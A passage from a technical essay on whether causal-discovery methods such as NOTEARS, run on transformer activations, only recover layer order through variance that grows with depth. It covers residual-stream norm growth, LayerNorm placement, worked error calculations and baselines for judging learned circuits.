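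Their proofs assume that the true graph is a single chain, fork or collider. They don't cover triangles, in which all three variables are linked and the reductions in loss from different arrows overlap.

### Where variance order and squared error disagree

A triangle is the main counterexample in Ng and colleagues, who dispute that high varsortability explains the success of NOTEARS. With the variables renamed to follow the causal order, their example is

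$$A=N_A,\qquad B=\tfrac12A+N_B,\qquad C=A+\tfrac12B+N_C$$

with noise variances of ½, 1 and ½. The variances of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.125 and about 1.53, so varsortability is 1. The true graph has an error equal to the sum of the noise variances, which is 2. But if we reverse the arrow between B and C, the error falls to about 1.92.

This happens because much of C's variance comes from A. Once we account for A, B has a variance of 1 left and C has only ¾. The two-variable rule applies to these remainders, so the arrow points from C to B. The squared error depends on the variances that remain after accounting for earlier variables, and these can be in a different order from the marginal variances.

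Ng and colleagues ran this example 100 times with a million samples each. NOTEARS, the equal-variance version of GOLEM and an exhaustive search all returned the graph with the reversed arrow. They call this result completely incorrect, which is too strong because two of the three arrows are right. But the result does show that a varsortability of 1 doesn't guarantee the right graph. Sortnregress would get the order right here, so it isn't equivalent to NOTEARS.

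The example doesn't depend on finely tuned numbers. Ng and colleagues proved that with three or more variables, such cases fill a region of nonzero volume in the space of possible weights and noise variances, though this doesn't establish how common they are in practice.

They also proved that squared error can find the right graph even when varsortability is low. For a chain of *d* variables, varsortability can be as low as 2/*d*, or 0.04 with 50 variables. For example, in a three-variable chain with B = 2A + *N*<sub>B</sub>, C = ½B + *N*<sub>C</sub> and all noise variances equal to 1, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 5 and 2.25, so sorting by variance puts B and C in the wrong order. But after accounting for A, B has a variance of 1 left and C has 1.25, and the true graph has the lowest error.

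If squared error doesn't simply follow the marginal variances, we need another reason why NOTEARS fails on standardized data. Ng and colleagues propose the noise ratio, which is the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. An earlier theorem by Loh and Bühlmann guarantees that minimising squared error finds the true graph, given unlimited data, if

$$\frac{\max_j\sigma_j^2}{\min_j\sigma_j^2}<1+\frac{\xi}{d}$$

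where $\sigma_j^2$ is the noise variance of variable *j* and ξ is the gap in score between the true graph and the next best one. When all the noise variances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the condition holds.

Standardization divides each variable's noise variance by its total variance. In the chain with variances 1, 2 and 3, equal noise variances of 1 become 1, ½ and ⅓, so the largest is 3 times the smallest. This ratio is much larger in big graphs. Ng and colleagues simulated 50-variable graphs with an average degree of 4 and equal noise variances, and found that standardization raised the ratio to about 2,079 on average. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, so poor performance is unsurprising.

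As a test, they increased the noise ratio from 1 to 1,024 without standardizing the data. All the squared-error methods got worse, including an exact search on the smaller graphs, and using a million samples didn't fix the problem. This supports their view that unequal noise is harmful in itself.

### How far do the two accounts conflict?

Ng and colleagues used a counterexample to refute the general claim that NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM perform well when varsortability is high. Reisach and colleagues had mostly made a weaker claim, that high varsortability may be the main reason for good results on typical simulated benchmarks. A few exceptions don't refute that claim, and sortnregress still matches NOTEARS on those benchmarks. Reisach and colleagues had also shown that varsortability isn't equivalent to one of the known conditions on noise variances.

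The collapse of NOTEARS after standardization doesn't show whether varsortability or the noise ratio explains its performance, because standardization changes both. It lowers varsortability to ½ and usually makes the noise variances unequal. The noise ratio seems to better explain when squared error is guaranteed to work, while varsortability better measures how easy a benchmark is to solve by sorting.

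Both sides accept that the graph NOTEARS returns depends on the scale of the variables. Multiplying one head's readings by a constant may therefore change the arrows, even with the same model and prompts. The two sides disagree about what to measure in a transformer to predict the direction of the arrows. Under varsortability, we would measure each node variable's variance across prompts. The triangle example suggests that we also need the variance left over after accounting for earlier components, because many heads read the same earlier outputs from the residual stream.

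## Does activation scale grow with depth in the variables being graphed?

NOTEARS tends to point arrows at variables with more variance, so if variance across prompts rises with depth, the learned arrows can reflect layer order. No published study seems to have measured whether variance rises this way for the heads of a circuit. Most of the evidence concerns the norm of the residual stream, which grows with depth in most pre-LN models. Variance across prompts probably also grows for single coordinates of the stream, but this is much less certain for the outputs of heads, which are what a circuit's graph usually contains.

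### Norm growth in GPT-2

The first detailed measurements date from 2023 and centre on GPT-2 XL, a pre-LN model with 48 layers. Researchers ran dozens of prompts through it, most of them written by GPT-4 to resemble GPT-2's training text. They recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer and every token position except the first. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to almost a fivefold increase.

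In most of the other open models, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, and in GPT-2 Small it grew even faster than exponentially. But in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm fell in the later layers, so it doesn't have to keep growing with depth in a pre-LN model.

To sustain 4.5% growth, a layer must write a vector whose norm is at least 4.5% of the stream's. This minimum is enough only if the vector points the same way as the stream. If the vector is at right angles, its norm must be about 30% of the stream's, because √(1 + 0.30²) ≈ 1.045. Either way, later layers have to write larger vectors than earlier ones. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP outputs grew at roughly the same rate as the stream. The attention outputs did so until about layer 30 and then grew more slowly.

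### What LayerNorm changes

Later layers write larger vectors, which is surprising because LayerNorm gives each of them an input of standard size. If the whole stream doubles, its mean μ and standard deviation σ double too, so the normalized value (*v* − μ)/σ stays the same. The stream's size therefore can't affect the size of a layer's output through the layer's input.

The remaining explanations are that later layers have larger weights or that some property that survives the rescaling, such as the number of features present, makes their outputs larger. The GPT-2 XL measurements mostly favour larger weights. The product of each head's value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes, grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the researchers fed the MLP layers random inputs of standard size, the outputs grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers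 30 and 43. The MLP evidence is weaker because random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real ones did, and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate.

Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) found a similar pattern across the GPT-2 family. The weights that write to the residual stream grew with depth, while most of those that read from it stayed flat or dropped early and then levelled off. The growth was much weaker in GPT-2 Large and XL than in Small and Medium. Growth in activation scale could also come from LayerNorm's learned scale γ. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives this as the likely source, because training usually penalises large weight matrices.

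The favoured explanation for this growth is that LayerNorm makes old information hard to cancel but easy to overshadow. To cancel a vector *v*, a later layer must write −*v* at the right size, but its rescaled input doesn't show how large *v* is in the stream. Writing larger new vectors makes *v* matter less and doesn't require that information. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) likewise describes the stream's magnitude as "close to free in the forward direction". The overshadowing explanation is still a guess, and the falling norms in some EleutherAI models suggest that cancellation is possible, perhaps because a model can learn to predict σ.

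*Learning in Compact Spaces* calculates that if *L* layers have each added an independent vector of norm 1, the stream's expected squared norm is *L*, so the next layer needs an output of norm about √*L* to overwrite it. If every layer wrote a vector as large as the stream and at right angles to it, the norm would grow by 41% per layer. In GPT-2 XL it grows by only 4.5% per layer, so a typical layer there adjusts the stream rather than replacing it.

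### Newer models and other designs

Norm growth is still common in recent pre-LN models. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) found that the norm rose 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base and 4.3-fold in GPT-2 Small over the layers analysed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) also found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a much steeper rise in Llama-3.2-1B, from an average norm of 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. The model has only 16 layers, so the numbering may count attention and MLP steps separately. The first token, which often has a very large norm, may inflate the average.

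The placement of LayerNorm makes a large difference. Kim and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters with each of the three placements and tracked the variance of their hidden states:

| Placement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Nearly constant | Roughly constant |
| Pre-LN | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
| Peri-LN (normalises each layer's input and output) | Not part of their summary | Roughly linear growth |

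Peri-LN slows the growth because every layer adds a vector of controlled size. If each addition contributes about the same variance, the total variance grows linearly with depth and the norm grows with the square root of depth. Gemma-2-2B, which uses Peri-LN, fits this pattern. Dhor and Chen measured only a 1.5-fold increase in its norm.

It is less clear that growth in pre-LN models is always exponential. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, describe it that way in their abstract, but their lemma only places it between linear and exponential. The lemma assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and gives

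$$\sigma_\ell^2=\sigma_1^2\,\Theta\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sigma_k}\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma_\ell^2$ is the variance at layer ℓ and Θ means "up to constant factors". Each layer multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/σ, which gets closer to 1 as σ rises. If we treat the formula as exact, the variance grows roughly with the square of depth. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, proved an exponential upper limit for pre-LN models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When they trained GPT-2 XL with a well-chosen penalty, the growth stayed below that limit.

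Other training and design choices matter too. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) links lower variance to stronger weight decay, longer inputs, attention heads that share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers, which run only part of the network for each token. Activations can therefore grow by quite different amounts in two pre-LN models of equal depth.

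Some newer designs change the running sum. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team behind the Kimi language models objects that each layer's share of the stream shrinks as the stream grows, which it calls dilution. The team's alternative, Attention Residuals, gives each layer a weighted combination of earlier outputs. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives a formula in which the weights are positive and add up to 1, so the combination can't be longer than the longest vector in it. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) found that its gated design greatly reduced the growth of layer outputs, to a level comparable to Attention Residuals.

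Three other designs control scale in different ways:

- *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) groups pre-LN layers into blocks and normalises the stream after each block. The scale can rise within a block and then reset, so a late layer may have a smaller scale than an earlier one.
- *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes each layer write at right angles to the stream and limits the size of the update. In one configuration, this cut the stream's norm about 120-fold compared with the baseline.
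- *Pangu Ultra* (2025) normalises each layer's output and starts the learned output scales at smaller values in deeper models.

Activation scale may still grow with depth in future models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers and reached a lower loss by widening the residual stream with depth than established methods did by damping its growth.

### From norm to variance across prompts

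Much of this literature uses "variance" for a quantity that structure learning doesn't use. Muhtar and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{var}=\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(h_{ij}-\bar h_i\big)^2$$

where $h_{ij}$ is coordinate *j* of the stream at token *i*, and $\bar h_i$ is the average of that token's own *d* coordinates. This measures the spread of the entries within one vector, averaged over tokens. If the entries average to zero, it equals the squared norm divided by *d*, so it is the norm in another form. A stream that was identical on every prompt could still have a large variance by this definition.

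The first token comes close to being such a case. It often carries massive activations, which are single entries far larger than the rest. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the norm at the first position spiked by a factor of 310 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and by a factor of 11 at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b. In GPT-2 XL, the norm at that position rises steeply, levels off and then dips near the end. But if every prompt starts with the same token, its activations are always the same, because the first token can attend only to itself. Every node variable at that position then has zero variance.

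A growing norm implies growing variance only if the fluctuations grow with the mean. Suppose a node variable has mean *m* and variance *s*² at one layer. If a later layer multiplies every value by *g*, the mean becomes *gm* and the variance *g*²*s*². With 4.5% growth per layer, the variance would rise by 9.2% per layer, or about 24-fold over the 36 layers in which GPT-2 XL's norm grows steadily. If the later layer instead adds the same constant to every value, the mean can rise just as much while the variance stays at *s*².

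Larger weights scale up a component's fluctuations as well as its average, while a larger bias adds a constant and leaves the variance unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, the bias of the attention outputs stays small until the final layers, where it rises sharply. The evidence that weights grow with depth therefore makes it plausible that variance also grows through most of the model, but this is an inference.

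The closest direct measurement comes from Conjecture, which ran about 10,000 random text sequences through GPT-2 Small and computed the covariance matrix of the residual stream at different layers. The singular values of this matrix were generally larger in later layers. They add up to the total variance of all the coordinates, so the total must have risen too, though not necessarily the variance of every coordinate. Random web text also varies much more than the prompts in a circuit study, which often share a template.

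Kan and colleagues proved that the variance of a single coordinate across inputs can grow no faster than the square of depth in a peri-LN model. This is an upper limit, so the variance could also stay flat or fall.

Templates can make variance rise for a reason unrelated to norm growth. Suppose every IOI prompt ends with the word "to", and we record the stream at that position. The word's embedding is the same on every prompt, so if the prompts also have the same length, the stream starts with zero variance. Variance then rises when attention heads bring in information from the names and other words, even in a post-LN model with a constant norm. At the position of the second name, variance starts above zero because the embedding already differs between prompts.

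### Does an early output still matter later?

The stream is the sum of all earlier outputs, but LayerNorm divides that sum by σ before a later layer reads it. If an early head writes a vector of fixed size and the stream grows by 4.5% per layer, the head's share of later layers' input halves about every 16 layers. For example, an output of norm 5 is 5% of a stream of norm 100, but after 30 layers of 5% growth, the stream's norm is about 432 and the output is 1.2% of it.

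This suggests that a model may have an effective layer horizon, a number of layers after which an output barely matters. An experiment on GPT-2 XL tested this by limiting each layer's input to the most recent outputs. With a very short horizon, the model's loss was close to 9, compared with about 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25 layers, then approached its normal value. GPT-2 Small, the model in the IOI work, seemed too shallow to show a clear horizon.

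The experiment probably understates how much early outputs matter. A horizon of 25 changes nothing for the first 25 or so layers, because all the outputs they receive are within it. The argument also assumes that a later layer reads all directions equally, but a head can have large weights for the direction in which an early head writes. Intermediate layers can also pass on information from early layers.

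Csordás and colleagues tested the influence of layers in Llama 3.1 70B more directly. Skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed the computations of later layers, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect. They also subtracted one layer's output from the input of each later layer, without letting the changes accumulate, and found that some strongly interacting layers were far apart. We therefore shouldn't rule out a connection between distant layers in a circuit just because the residual stream has grown.

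Even so, the horizon matters for structure learning. If an early head's output makes up a small share of a late head's input, other components will probably cause most of the late head's variation, so the two heads may be only weakly correlated even when the connection is real.

### Comparing the possible node variables

The answer for a particular graph depends on which number represents each component. For six common choices, the expected trends are:

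| Node variable | Does variance across prompts rise with depth? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stream coordinate | Usually, in pre-LN models | Partly measured in GPT-2 Small |
| Stream norm | Yes, if norms on all prompts grow in proportion | Inferred from norm growth |
| Head output norm | Possibly, with many exceptions | Inferred from weights and layer outputs |
| Head output projected on a task direction | Depends mainly on the head's role | Inferred |
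| Normalised input | No automatic rise | Derived from the LayerNorm formula |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Depends on scaling and how often it is active | Inferred |

**Stream coordinate.** If *x* is the coordinate's value and *f* is the amount that the next layer adds to it, the new variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x+f)=\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(f)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,f)$$

This is higher than before unless *f* tends to offset *x* enough that their covariance is below −½Var(*f*). We can't assume that the covariance is zero, because Gahtan and colleagues found correlated updates in all sixteen models they studied. It can also be negative. Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B add updates that point partly against the stream, while most later layers reinforce it. They compared whole vectors on ten maths problems, so their measurements show that offsetting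 happens but not how it affects a coordinate's variance. A stream coordinate also represents a component poorly, because it contains contributions from every earlier layer.

The variance of the residual stream norm across prompts grows with depth if the norm grows by a similar percentage on every prompt, but not if it grows by the same amount. Suppose the norms on two prompts are 90 and 110 at one layer. If both double, the gap between them doubles to 40 and the variance quadruples. If both rise by 100, the gap is still 20 and the variance doesn't change. The measured growth rates are averages, so they don't distinguish between these cases. In a post-LN model with γ = 1 and β = 0, the norm is the same on every prompt at every depth, so its variance is zero.

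**Head output norm** is the reduction that Li and colleagues used for their correlation networks. Conjecture found that output weights grow with depth in GPT-2 Small, which makes a rising trend plausible in the IOI model. However, a head's output also depends on where it attends. A late head that always attends to a fixed first token will write nearly the same vector on every prompt, so its norm will hardly vary, however large its weights are. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of attention and MLP layers grew more slowly than the residual stream, and attention outputs shrank especially sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the model. Peri-LN restricts the combined output of all the heads in a layer, but one head's share can still vary.

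When the graphed variable is a head's output projected on a task direction, its variance probably depends more on the head's function than on its depth. If we project every IOI head onto the direction that raises a name's score, the Name Movers should vary a lot because they write names, while a Duplicate Token Head may vary little because it writes a different kind of signal. Variance would then be higher late in the circuit even if the model's activation scale didn't change with depth. But a late head with no role in the task could have almost no variance. If we give each head its own direction, the lengths of the chosen vectors also affect how the heads rank by variance.

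Variance can reflect information that the task needs. Dhor and Chen removed eight principal components, which are directions of high variance, from GPT-2 Small's stream at layer 9. The model's preference for the right name fell by 60%, whereas removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%. This result covers a single layer, so it doesn't show how variance changes between layers.

**Normalised input.** As in the stream of a post-LN model, the squared norm of the input is fixed if γ = 1 and β = 0, so the variances of its coordinates can't add up to more than 768 in GPT-2 Small. Their total can still rise within that limit if the part that is constant across prompts shrinks. For example, at the final "to" of an IOI prompt, nearly all of the input is constant at first, and a larger share varies once attention has brought in the names. If we record the input after LayerNorm applies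 its learned scale γ, and γ is larger in later layers, the norm can grow too.

**Sparse-autoencoder feature.** A feature is zero on most inputs, so its variance depends on how often it is active. If it is active on a share *p* of prompts, with mean *m* and variance *s*² when active, its overall variance is

$$p\,s^2+p(1-p)\,m^2$$

If we ignore the first term, a feature that is active on half of the prompts with strength 2 has a variance of 1, and one that is active on 1% of them with strength 10 has almost the same variance. Depth can affect the strengths if researchers train an autoencoder for each layer on unscaled activations, because later autoencoders reconstruct larger vectors. If they first rescale each layer's activations to a common size, most of that effect should disappear, and differences in how often features are active will probably matter more.

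## Would growing scale be enough to recover layer order, and would that confirm a circuit?

In a simple model of the residual stream, minimizing squared error recovers the layer order even if the layers add only noise. The model, given below, combines the mathematics of NOTEARS with the norm growth measured in GPT-2 XL. The result is a derivation, and nobody seems to have tested it by running NOTEARS on a transformer. The model also applies better to the residual stream than to attention heads, and even a perfectly recovered order would be little evidence of which heads are connected.

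### A worked model of the stream

Take one coordinate of the stream and write $X_l$ for its value after layer *l*. Each layer adds an update $U_l$:

$$X_l = X_{l-1} + U_l$$

We can assume that each update is independent of everything before it, and that the standard deviation of $X_l$ across prompts grows by 4.5% per layer, the rate at which the stream's norm grows between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL. If that rate held for 48 layers, the norm would grow about 8.3-fold. The variance would grow about 68-fold, assuming it follows the square of the norm.

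For two neighbouring layers, set the earlier variance to 1. The later variance is then 1.045² ≈ 1.092, and the squared correlation between the two layers is 1/1.092 ≈ 0.916. The two-variable formula gives

$$\text{forward arrow: } 1 + 0.092 = 1.092$$

$$\text{backward arrow: } 1.092 + 0.084 = 1.176$$

The forward arrow has the lower error, so NOTEARS should prefer it.

The same holds for the whole chain. Suppose we add the layers to a graph one at a time, in any order, and predict each from those already there. The first layer's error is its own variance. When we add a layer deeper than all the others so far, its error is the variance that the stream has gained since the deepest of them. These errors add up to the variance of the final layer, which is about 68 if the stream starts with variance 1. Any layer that we add after a deeper one contributes extra error, so the layer order has the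 lowest total because only it avoids this. The fully reversed order has a total error of about 130.

This argument doesn't depend on the 4.5% figure, because adding independent updates with nonzero variance always increases the variance of a running sum. The best graph is the chain from each layer to the next, which is correct for the stream. But the same graph would be correct for a model whose layers wrote random numbers, so it isn't evidence of what the layers compute.

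The derivation assumes unlimited data and a solver that finds the best graph. With few prompts, chance can reverse the order of neighbouring layers, because their variances differ by only 9%. Mechanistic Validity's example command uses 40 prompts. If the values are Gaussian, two neighbouring layers would be in the right order about 82% of the time with 40 prompts and about 99.5% of the time with 300. Layers ten steps apart would almost always be in the right order even with 40.

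### From the stream to heads

The nodes of a circuit are usually heads, which correspond to the updates $U_l$ rather than to the running sum $X_l$. The updates are independent in the model, so a graph over them should have no arrows, however steeply their variances rise. Growing scale can orient an arrow only where a correlation already exists.

Real heads are often correlated because they respond to the same prompt. For example, two heads ten layers apart might both react to some property of the prompt, giving their node variables a correlation of 0.5, even though neither head reads the other's output. If the earlier head's variance is 1 and standard deviation grows by 4.5% per layer, the later head's variance is 2.41. The squared error is then 3.41 with no arrow, 3.16 with an arrow from the later head to the earlier one, and 2.81 with an arrow from the earlier head to the later one. NOTEARS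 with a small penalty would therefore draw the forward arrow, with a weight of 0.78, well above the usual cutoff of 0.3. If the published circuit contains this connection, the arrow counts as a match, although the heads don't interact.

A researcher could avoid this mistake by recording the component that detects the shared property and including it in the graph. But a graph restricted to a circuit leaves out most of the model. Yin and colleagues, who learn circuits by sparse regression, acknowledge that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity hold only approximately in transformers. They argue that the L1 penalty removes weak dependencies, whether from omitted components or small genuine effects, and leaves a conservative map of the strongest ones. That seems reasonable for a map of dependencies, but it doesn't justify a claim about connections, because an omitted component can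 make two heads strongly correlated.

Growing scale also makes long forward arrows more likely to pass the cutoff, because an arrow's weight rises with the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. At 4.5% growth per layer, a component 30 layers later has 3.7 times the standard deviation, so a correlation of 0.08 is enough to produce a weight of 0.3 if the penalty is negligible. Between neighbouring layers, the same weight requires a correlation of about 0.29. With 40 prompts, two unrelated variables will have a correlation of at least 0.08 in magnitude about 60% of the time.

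### Where the prediction weakens

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so any arrow between them is wrong. If two of them are correlated, minimising squared error will still favour an arrow from the head that varies less to the one that varies more. In a graph of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, 792 of the 10,296 pairs are in the same layer, or about 8%. The share can be higher in a circuit whose heads cluster in a few layers.

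Heads in the same layer can write very different amounts. In the model, a late head that writes a quarter as much as a typical head in its layer varies less than a typical head 30 layers earlier. Between neighbouring layers, a 5% difference is enough to reverse the order.

To estimate how much this matters, we can assume that the heads' standard deviations are lognormally distributed around the typical value for their layer, with about two thirds of heads within a factor of two of it. At 4.5% growth per layer, the later head would have the higher variance in about 74% of cross-layer pairs in a 48-layer model, but in only about 58% in a 12-layer model. GPT-2 Small's stream grows faster, and if the outputs of its heads grew 4.3-fold over the 12 layers, as Dhor and Chen found for the norm of the stream, the share would be about 71%. These shares are close to the varsortability of about 0.66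 above which Reisach and colleagues found that sorting by variance beat a random order, though varsortability counts only the directed paths in the true graph. If heads differ this much, NOTEARS could recover only a rough order from variance in a small model.

Scale doesn't always grow evenly with depth. In some EleutherAI models, the residual stream's norm falls in the later layers. If the variance across prompts falls there too, squared error will favour arrows from later layers to earlier ones. In GPT-2 XL, attention outputs grow more slowly after about layer 30, so variance should separate the late heads less clearly than the middle ones.

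The assumption of independent updates conflicts with measurements from GPT-2 XL. If attention and MLP outputs were unrelated to the residual stream, outputs of their size would produce much less than 4.5% growth, so they must point partly along it. The arrow between neighbouring layers still points the same way. In the extreme case, where every update is exactly 4.5% of the current value, the forward error is 1 and the backward error is 1.092. But every layer would then be an exact multiple of every other, so squared error would be the same whichever earlier layer an arrow came from.

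Other kinds of dependence can reverse arrows. The whole stream after layer 9 determines the stream after layer 10, but this isn't true of a single coordinate. Information can leave the graphed coordinate, travel in the others, and return several layers later. The coordinate at layer 10 may then depend on its value at layer 7 by a route that bypasses its values at layers 8 and 9. In Ng and colleagues' triangle, which has this form, squared error reverses an arrow even though the variances rise in the right order.

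### Why the right order is not the right circuit

Kugler and colleagues treat perfect varsortability and a known temporal order as the same kind of assumption, since either one gives the order of the variables. A transformer's architecture already gives the temporal order, so an order learned from variance can at best agree with it. Any support for a circuit therefore has to come from which of the possible arrows appear in the learned graph.

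A small example shows how much layer order alone can raise a score. Suppose there are six components, two in each of three layers. Of the 15 pairs of components, three are within a layer, which leaves 12 possible forward arrows. Suppose also that the true circuit has five of these 12 and that a method draws five arrows at random.

*Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) gives the expected number of correct links, ignoring direction, as the number of links guessed at random times the number of true links, divided by the number of possible links. Guessing 5 links when 5 of the 15 possible links are true gives 5 × 5/15 ≈ 1.67. If the method also guesses the order, half of these correct links will point the wrong way on average, which leaves 0.83 correct arrows. If it respects the layers, it chooses from only 12 pairs, and the expected number rises to 5 × 5/12 ≈ 2.08.

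Order learned from variance falls between these two cases. Even if it is correct across layers, it doesn't show which components share a layer. The last column of the table shows how often each graph would pass the rule on Mechanistic Validity's A13 page that SHD must be below 5.

| Graph | Correct arrows | Average SHD | Passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 0 | 5 | Never |
| Five random arrows, random order | 0.83 | 7.5 | About 3% of the time |
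| Five random arrows, correct order from variance | 1.67 | 6.67 | 17% |
| Five random arrows, known layers | 2.08 | 5.83 | 31% |
| All 12 forward arrows | 5 | 7 | Never |
| True circuit | 5 | 0 | Always |

(The 3% treats the direction of each arrow as a separate coin toss.)

Knowing the layers, with no knowledge of the circuit, multiplies the number of correct arrows by 2.5. Knowing the direction doubles the number, and excluding pairs in the same layer accounts for the rest of the gain. But order alone doesn't reproduce the circuit. The average graph still misses about three of the five true arrows and has a larger SHD than a graph with no arrows.

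This affects how strongly a pass supports the circuit. Suppose NOTEARS would pass 90% of the time if the published circuit were right. A pass would then be about 30 times as likely as it is for random graphs in a random order. If variance supplies the order whether or not the circuit is right, the ratio is only about 5, which is still some support, but much less than the researcher might think. The ratio of 5 also assumes that a method with no information about the circuit draws its arrows at random. NOTEARS tends to draw arrows between strongly correlated pairs. If the published circuit connects heads that respond to the same words, those heads could be correlated without any direct connection, and the match could be closer than random arrows would produce.

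The problem is smaller for large, sparse circuits. Suppose a circuit of 26 heads had 40 arrows, and a method drew 40 at random. It would find about 5 of the real arrows with a correct order, for an SHD of about 70, and 2 or 3 with a random order, for an SHD of about 73. Order barely matters because there are 325 possible pairs of heads. If a learned graph matched 30 of the 40 arrows, something besides order would have to explain it, such as real connections or shared responses to the prompt.

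Random graphs are already used as a baseline, but the usual version doesn't distinguish recovering the order from recovering the arrows. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares each learned graph with a random DAG that has the same nodes and the same number of arrows, and finds that its method does substantially better. This shows that the method's score doesn't come only from drawing the right number of arrows. In the six-component example, though, a method that recovered only the order would also beat such a baseline, averaging 1.67 correct arrows against 0.83.

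High scores can also be misleading for graphs with many links. In Petersen's example, the true graph has five variables and eight of the ten possible links. Random graphs with seven links had a median precision (the share of drawn links that were right) of 0.86 and a median recall (the share of true links they found) of 0.75.

The metric also affects how much a method's score depends on recovering layer order. Kugler and colleagues use the ancestor adjustment identification distance. For each pair of variables, it checks whether the learned graph identifies the right variables to control for when estimating the effect of one on the other. In the six-component example, the graph with all 12 forward arrows would have a distance of zero, the best possible, although seven of its arrows are false. This makes sense for estimating effects, since controlling for everything in the earlier layers is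 enough. But a circuit is a claim about which connections exist, so a perfect score wouldn't confirm one.

### What real data sets show

Real data sets differ widely in how variance relates to causal order. The protein data from the NOTEARS paper have a varsortability of 0.57, near the middle of the range. Most of the algorithms that Reisach and colleagues tested on these data did about as well as a regression in random order or a graph with no arrows.

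Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, measured varsortability in two kinds of physical system whose causal structure is largely known. The first was rivers, where they used records of extreme flow at stations and took the downstream direction as the causal order. The second was the Causal Chamber, a set of physical devices built for testing causal methods, in which the experimenter controls some of the variables. To adapt the measure to time series, they left out pairs of variables that influence each other in a loop.

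Varsortability was 0.07 for the Danube and between 0.29 and 0.43 for three stretches of the Colorado. In the Causal Chamber, it was 0.78 for one data set and at least 0.90 for the other 16. The table compares how well three versions of sortnregress recovered the graphs, measured by F1 score:

| Data set | Varsortability | Rising variance | Random order | Falling variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
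| Middle Colorado | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Lower Colorado | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Upper Colorado | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Causal Chamber, camera | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Causal Chamber, Malus | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The two Causal Chamber rows are the most relevant to circuits. Variance gives the causal order almost perfectly, yet sorting by it and then running a regression recovers the graph poorly. On the Malus data, the score is only 0.05 higher than with a random order. The six-component example had the same gap between recovering the order and recovering the arrows, but these data are measurements of a real system. A very low varsortability doesn't necessarily make the arrows easy to find either. On the Danube data, sorting by falling variance scored 0.20, while PCMCI+, a method based on independence tests, scored 0.56.

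Lohse and Wahl hypothesize physical reasons for the two patterns. A river widens and its catchment grows towards the mouth, which may reduce the effect of extreme flows on its velocity. In the Causal Chamber, the variables the experimenter sets come first in the causal order, and turbulence and other noise may accumulate after them. Lohse and Wahl also note that treating the direction of flow as causal is open to dispute, because an extreme event downstream can dam the water above it.

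These results have led to different conclusions. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites the two opposite extremes as a sign that the consistently high sortability of simulated data is unrealistic. Lohse and Wahl conclude that discarding scale as arbitrary is premature, because it may carry real causal information. The two views are compatible. Variance can be informative in a particular system, but the direction of the pattern depends on how that system works, so we can't assume it in advance.

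A transformer could resemble either system. The residual stream accumulates updates, much as noise may accumulate in the Causal Chamber, but some layers write updates that oppose what is already in the stream and may reduce its variance. We would have to measure how variance changes with depth separately for each model, set of prompts and choice of node variable.

No published study seems to have measured varsortability in the activations of any neural network. The closest evidence is Conjecture's finding that the total variance of GPT-2 Small's residual stream rises with depth, but that finding doesn't cover individual heads. Varsortability would be easier to measure in a transformer than in most fields, where researchers need the true graph to calculate it. They could record each component's variance and count how often the later of two components in different layers has the higher variance,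 without knowing the circuit.

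## Does standardizing the activations remove the problem?

Standardizing the activations may not remove the problem. It subtracts each node variable's mean across prompts and divides by its standard deviation, which makes the variances equal, so NOTEARS cannot infer the layer order from them. But standardizing leaves every correlation unchanged, and the correlations can also reveal the order. Whether they do in a transformer depends on how variance grows from layer to layer.

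### Three operations that are easy to confuse

"Normalising the activations" could mean standardizing each node variable across prompts, dividing every activation in a layer by that layer's average norm, or rescaling each token's vector as LayerNorm does. Only standardizing makes all the marginal variances equal.

Suppose we record vectors with four entries on two prompts. The early layer's vectors are (7, −7, 1, −1) and (5, −5, 5, −5), both with norm 10. The late layer's vectors are (7, −7, 1, −1) and (21, −21, 3, −3), with norms 10 and 30. The node variable is the first entry of each vector.

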